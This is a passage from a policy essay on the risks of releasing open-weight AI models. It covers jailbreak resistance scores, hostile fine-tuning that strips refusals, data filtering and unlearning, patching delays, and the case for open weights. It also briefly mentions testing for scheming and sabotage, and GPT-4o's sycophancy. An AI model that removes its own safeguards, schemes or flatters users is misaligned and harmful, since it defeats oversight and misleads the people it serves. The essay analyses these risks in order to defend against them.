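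The guardrails also made the model much harder to misuse. Attackers who adapted their jailbreaks lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk, and guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points. Concordia judged the model's dangerous abilities to be below those of the best open-weight models, so publishing it probably added little risk. But the assessment appeared more than three months after the August version it covers, so if the testers had found a catastrophic ability, DeepSeek could have stopped only its own service.

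Concordia tested the model through DeepSeek's interface, so the refusals that DeepSeek had trained into it were still there. Someone with the weights can go beyond removing the guardrails and retrain the model, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for worst-case assessments to measure what a model can do after malicious fine-tuning.

A few developers already do this. OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss open-weight models to make them harmful and reported that the results stayed below its threshold for high capability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, ran a fine-tuning study of its Inkling models and gave four outside organisations early access to test for general misuse, harm to vulnerable users, help with weapons and cyberattacks, and signs of scheming or sabotage. In *A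 Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company concludes that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models. This is plausible for models behind the frontier, and the company's method is the best of those described here.

Users may later get more out of a model than the testers did, so the capability limit for delivering a model should be well below the level at which it becomes dangerous. The margin should be wider for a permanent copy than for a hosted one.

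### Filtering the training data

If a model has never learned something dangerous, nobody can recover that knowledge by switching off the model's refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) is the leading test of this idea. The researchers trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They used a list of terms to flag suspect documents, then a classifier to select which of those to remove. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation used for training.

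The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated tasks. The researchers then attacked the filtered models by training them on biothreat-related text. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens. Their resistance was more than ten times that of models whose developers had added safeguards after the main training.

That gain is impressive, but it would not stop a well-equipped attacker. The largest of these attacks takes about 1.2 × 10^19 calculations, using the rule of thumb of six calculations per parameter per token. A chip performing 4 × 10^14 calculations a second would finish in under nine hours. The attacker also has to find and prepare suitable text, which may be harder than getting the chip.

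The models could also use dangerous information that someone gave them, for example through a search tool. This weakens filtering most for capable agents, which can look things up and reason about what they find. The models in the experiment were about 145 times smaller than Mistral Large 4, so the result may not apply to a model of that size.

Moonshot's figures, from a model of frontier size, are less encouraging. The exploit score rose by 57.2 points between Kimi K3 and the unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro, and filtering reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, or a sixth. Part of the reason may be that the two models share a base and differ mainly in later training, as Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, so the new model probably kept whatever K3 had already learned. Hacking is also much closer to ordinary programming than weapons biology is to ordinary science, and Moonshot wanted to keep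 the model's coding skills. Filtering therefore looks more promising for biology than for cyberattacks.

Some buyers will not want a filtered model. A hospital loses little if its model lacks information about weapons, but a vaccine laboratory may need some of that information, and a military cyber unit may be buying the model for the skills a developer would remove.

### Removing knowledge later and resisting change

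Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers would like to remove dangerous knowledge from a model they already have, which researchers call unlearning. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that unlearning has tended to hide knowledge instead of deleting it, and that very little further training has been enough to undo state-of-the-art methods. Even if the deletion works, a user can supply the information again in a prompt.

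Other methods train a model so that later changes to its weights don't easily restore the harmful ability. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, the best combinations of unlearning and tamper resistance withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. That is far fewer than the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*, although the experiments are not directly comparable.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), which proposes a graded approach to releasing weights, calls safeguards built into a model promising but early-stage. Developers should use them to discourage casual misuse, especially data filtering, which costs little. But if a model would be above the threshold without these safeguards, developers should not treat them as a reason to deliver it.

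### What a delay gives defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits without human guidance. If Anthropic had published the weights that month, attackers would have had the model before anyone could fix most of those flaws. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones on cyber skills by four to seven months. By that estimate, defenders had until sometime between August and November to fix the flaws before a comparable model was free to download.

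How much they can do in that time depends on how fast they patch. If they fix half of the remaining flaws every 60 days, the share still open after *t* days is 2^(−t/60).

| Time between hosted release and delivery | Flaws still open |
|---|---|
| 12 days, Moonshot's planned gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro | 87% |
| 23 days, Mistral's gap for Large 4 | 77% |
| 120 days | 25% |
| 210 days | 9% |

So gaps of two or three weeks give defenders very little. Patching is also uneven, because some old machines never get fixed. A delay is useful only if defenders can work with the model in the meantime, so Thinking Machines Lab suggests widening access in stages, with monitored hosted use and vetting of defenders. It also warns that each stage must be short enough for the lessons to stay relevant as models improve.

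A short hosted period is more useful for finding ordinary faults. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy within three days, so a two-week wait would have kept the faulty version out of customers' permanent copies. A wait that short would still miss faults that take months to appear.

### Older models and less careful suppliers

These precautions leave buyers with an older or weaker model. Under DeepSeek's tiers, its most capable models may be available abroad only as a hosted service, so anyone there running a model locally would have to use an earlier or less risky one. This is a minor loss for a company that wants its own copy only as a fallback, but a serious one for a defence ministry that can't use a hosted service and faces opponents with newer models.

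Some of these buyers will go to a supplier with fewer checks, and if enough of them do, the checks could increase total risk. Suppose a careful developer's model carries a risk of 1 without checks, and a careless supplier's model carries a risk of 1.5. If checks reduce the careful developer's risk to 0.2, total risk falls unless more than 62 per cent of its buyers leave for the careless supplier. If they reduce it only to 0.8, total risk rises once 29 per cent leave. Developers should therefore insist on the few precautions that reduce risk a lot, such as a threshold for the most dangerous abilities, and drop those that mostly annoy customers.

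The less careful suppliers may also become more careful. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* describes Chinese laboratories as the global default for open weights. Two of the most important, Moonshot and DeepSeek, announced limits within six weeks of each other this autumn. Since January 2025, observers have expected Beijing to force Chinese developers to close their models, but Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the releases have continued. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. If it did, a European ministry could choose a well-tested open model from an American developer, and the developer would lose fewer customers by testing properly.

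### The case for open weights

Publishing weights has benefits that a hosted service can't easily match. Outsiders can study the model without the developer's permission, and can repeat the developer's safety tests or contradict their results. Thinking Machines Lab points out that every model carries the assumptions and biases of the people who trained it, and that others can inspect and revise them when the weights are open. Open weights also offer the privacy and freedom from refusals that attract buyers, and let more security teams examine old, neglected software.

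Open weights also spread power. If only a few companies can run the best models, those companies and the governments with authority over them decide who may use one and for what. The June order made that danger much more believable. DeepSeek also argues that open models reduce dependence on any single point of failure.

These are good reasons to publish most models, including many that a cautious developer might prefer to keep private. They are weaker for the few models that would give anyone who downloads them new help with mass-casualty weapons or attacks on vital services. Outside researchers can inspect the weights of such a model on secure machines, although the developer chooses the researchers unless the law provides otherwise. Concentrated power is harder to address, because withholding the most capable models leaves that power with their developers.

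Delaying release is the best compromise where defences can improve. Once people have fixed the flaws that a model could exploit, publishing it does less harm, and everyone still gets the benefits, though later. Thinking Machines Lab expects some models to become safe enough to open after such a delay. Defences against biological weapons improve much more slowly than software defences, so a model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon may have to stay hosted for many years, however much buyers would pay for the weights.
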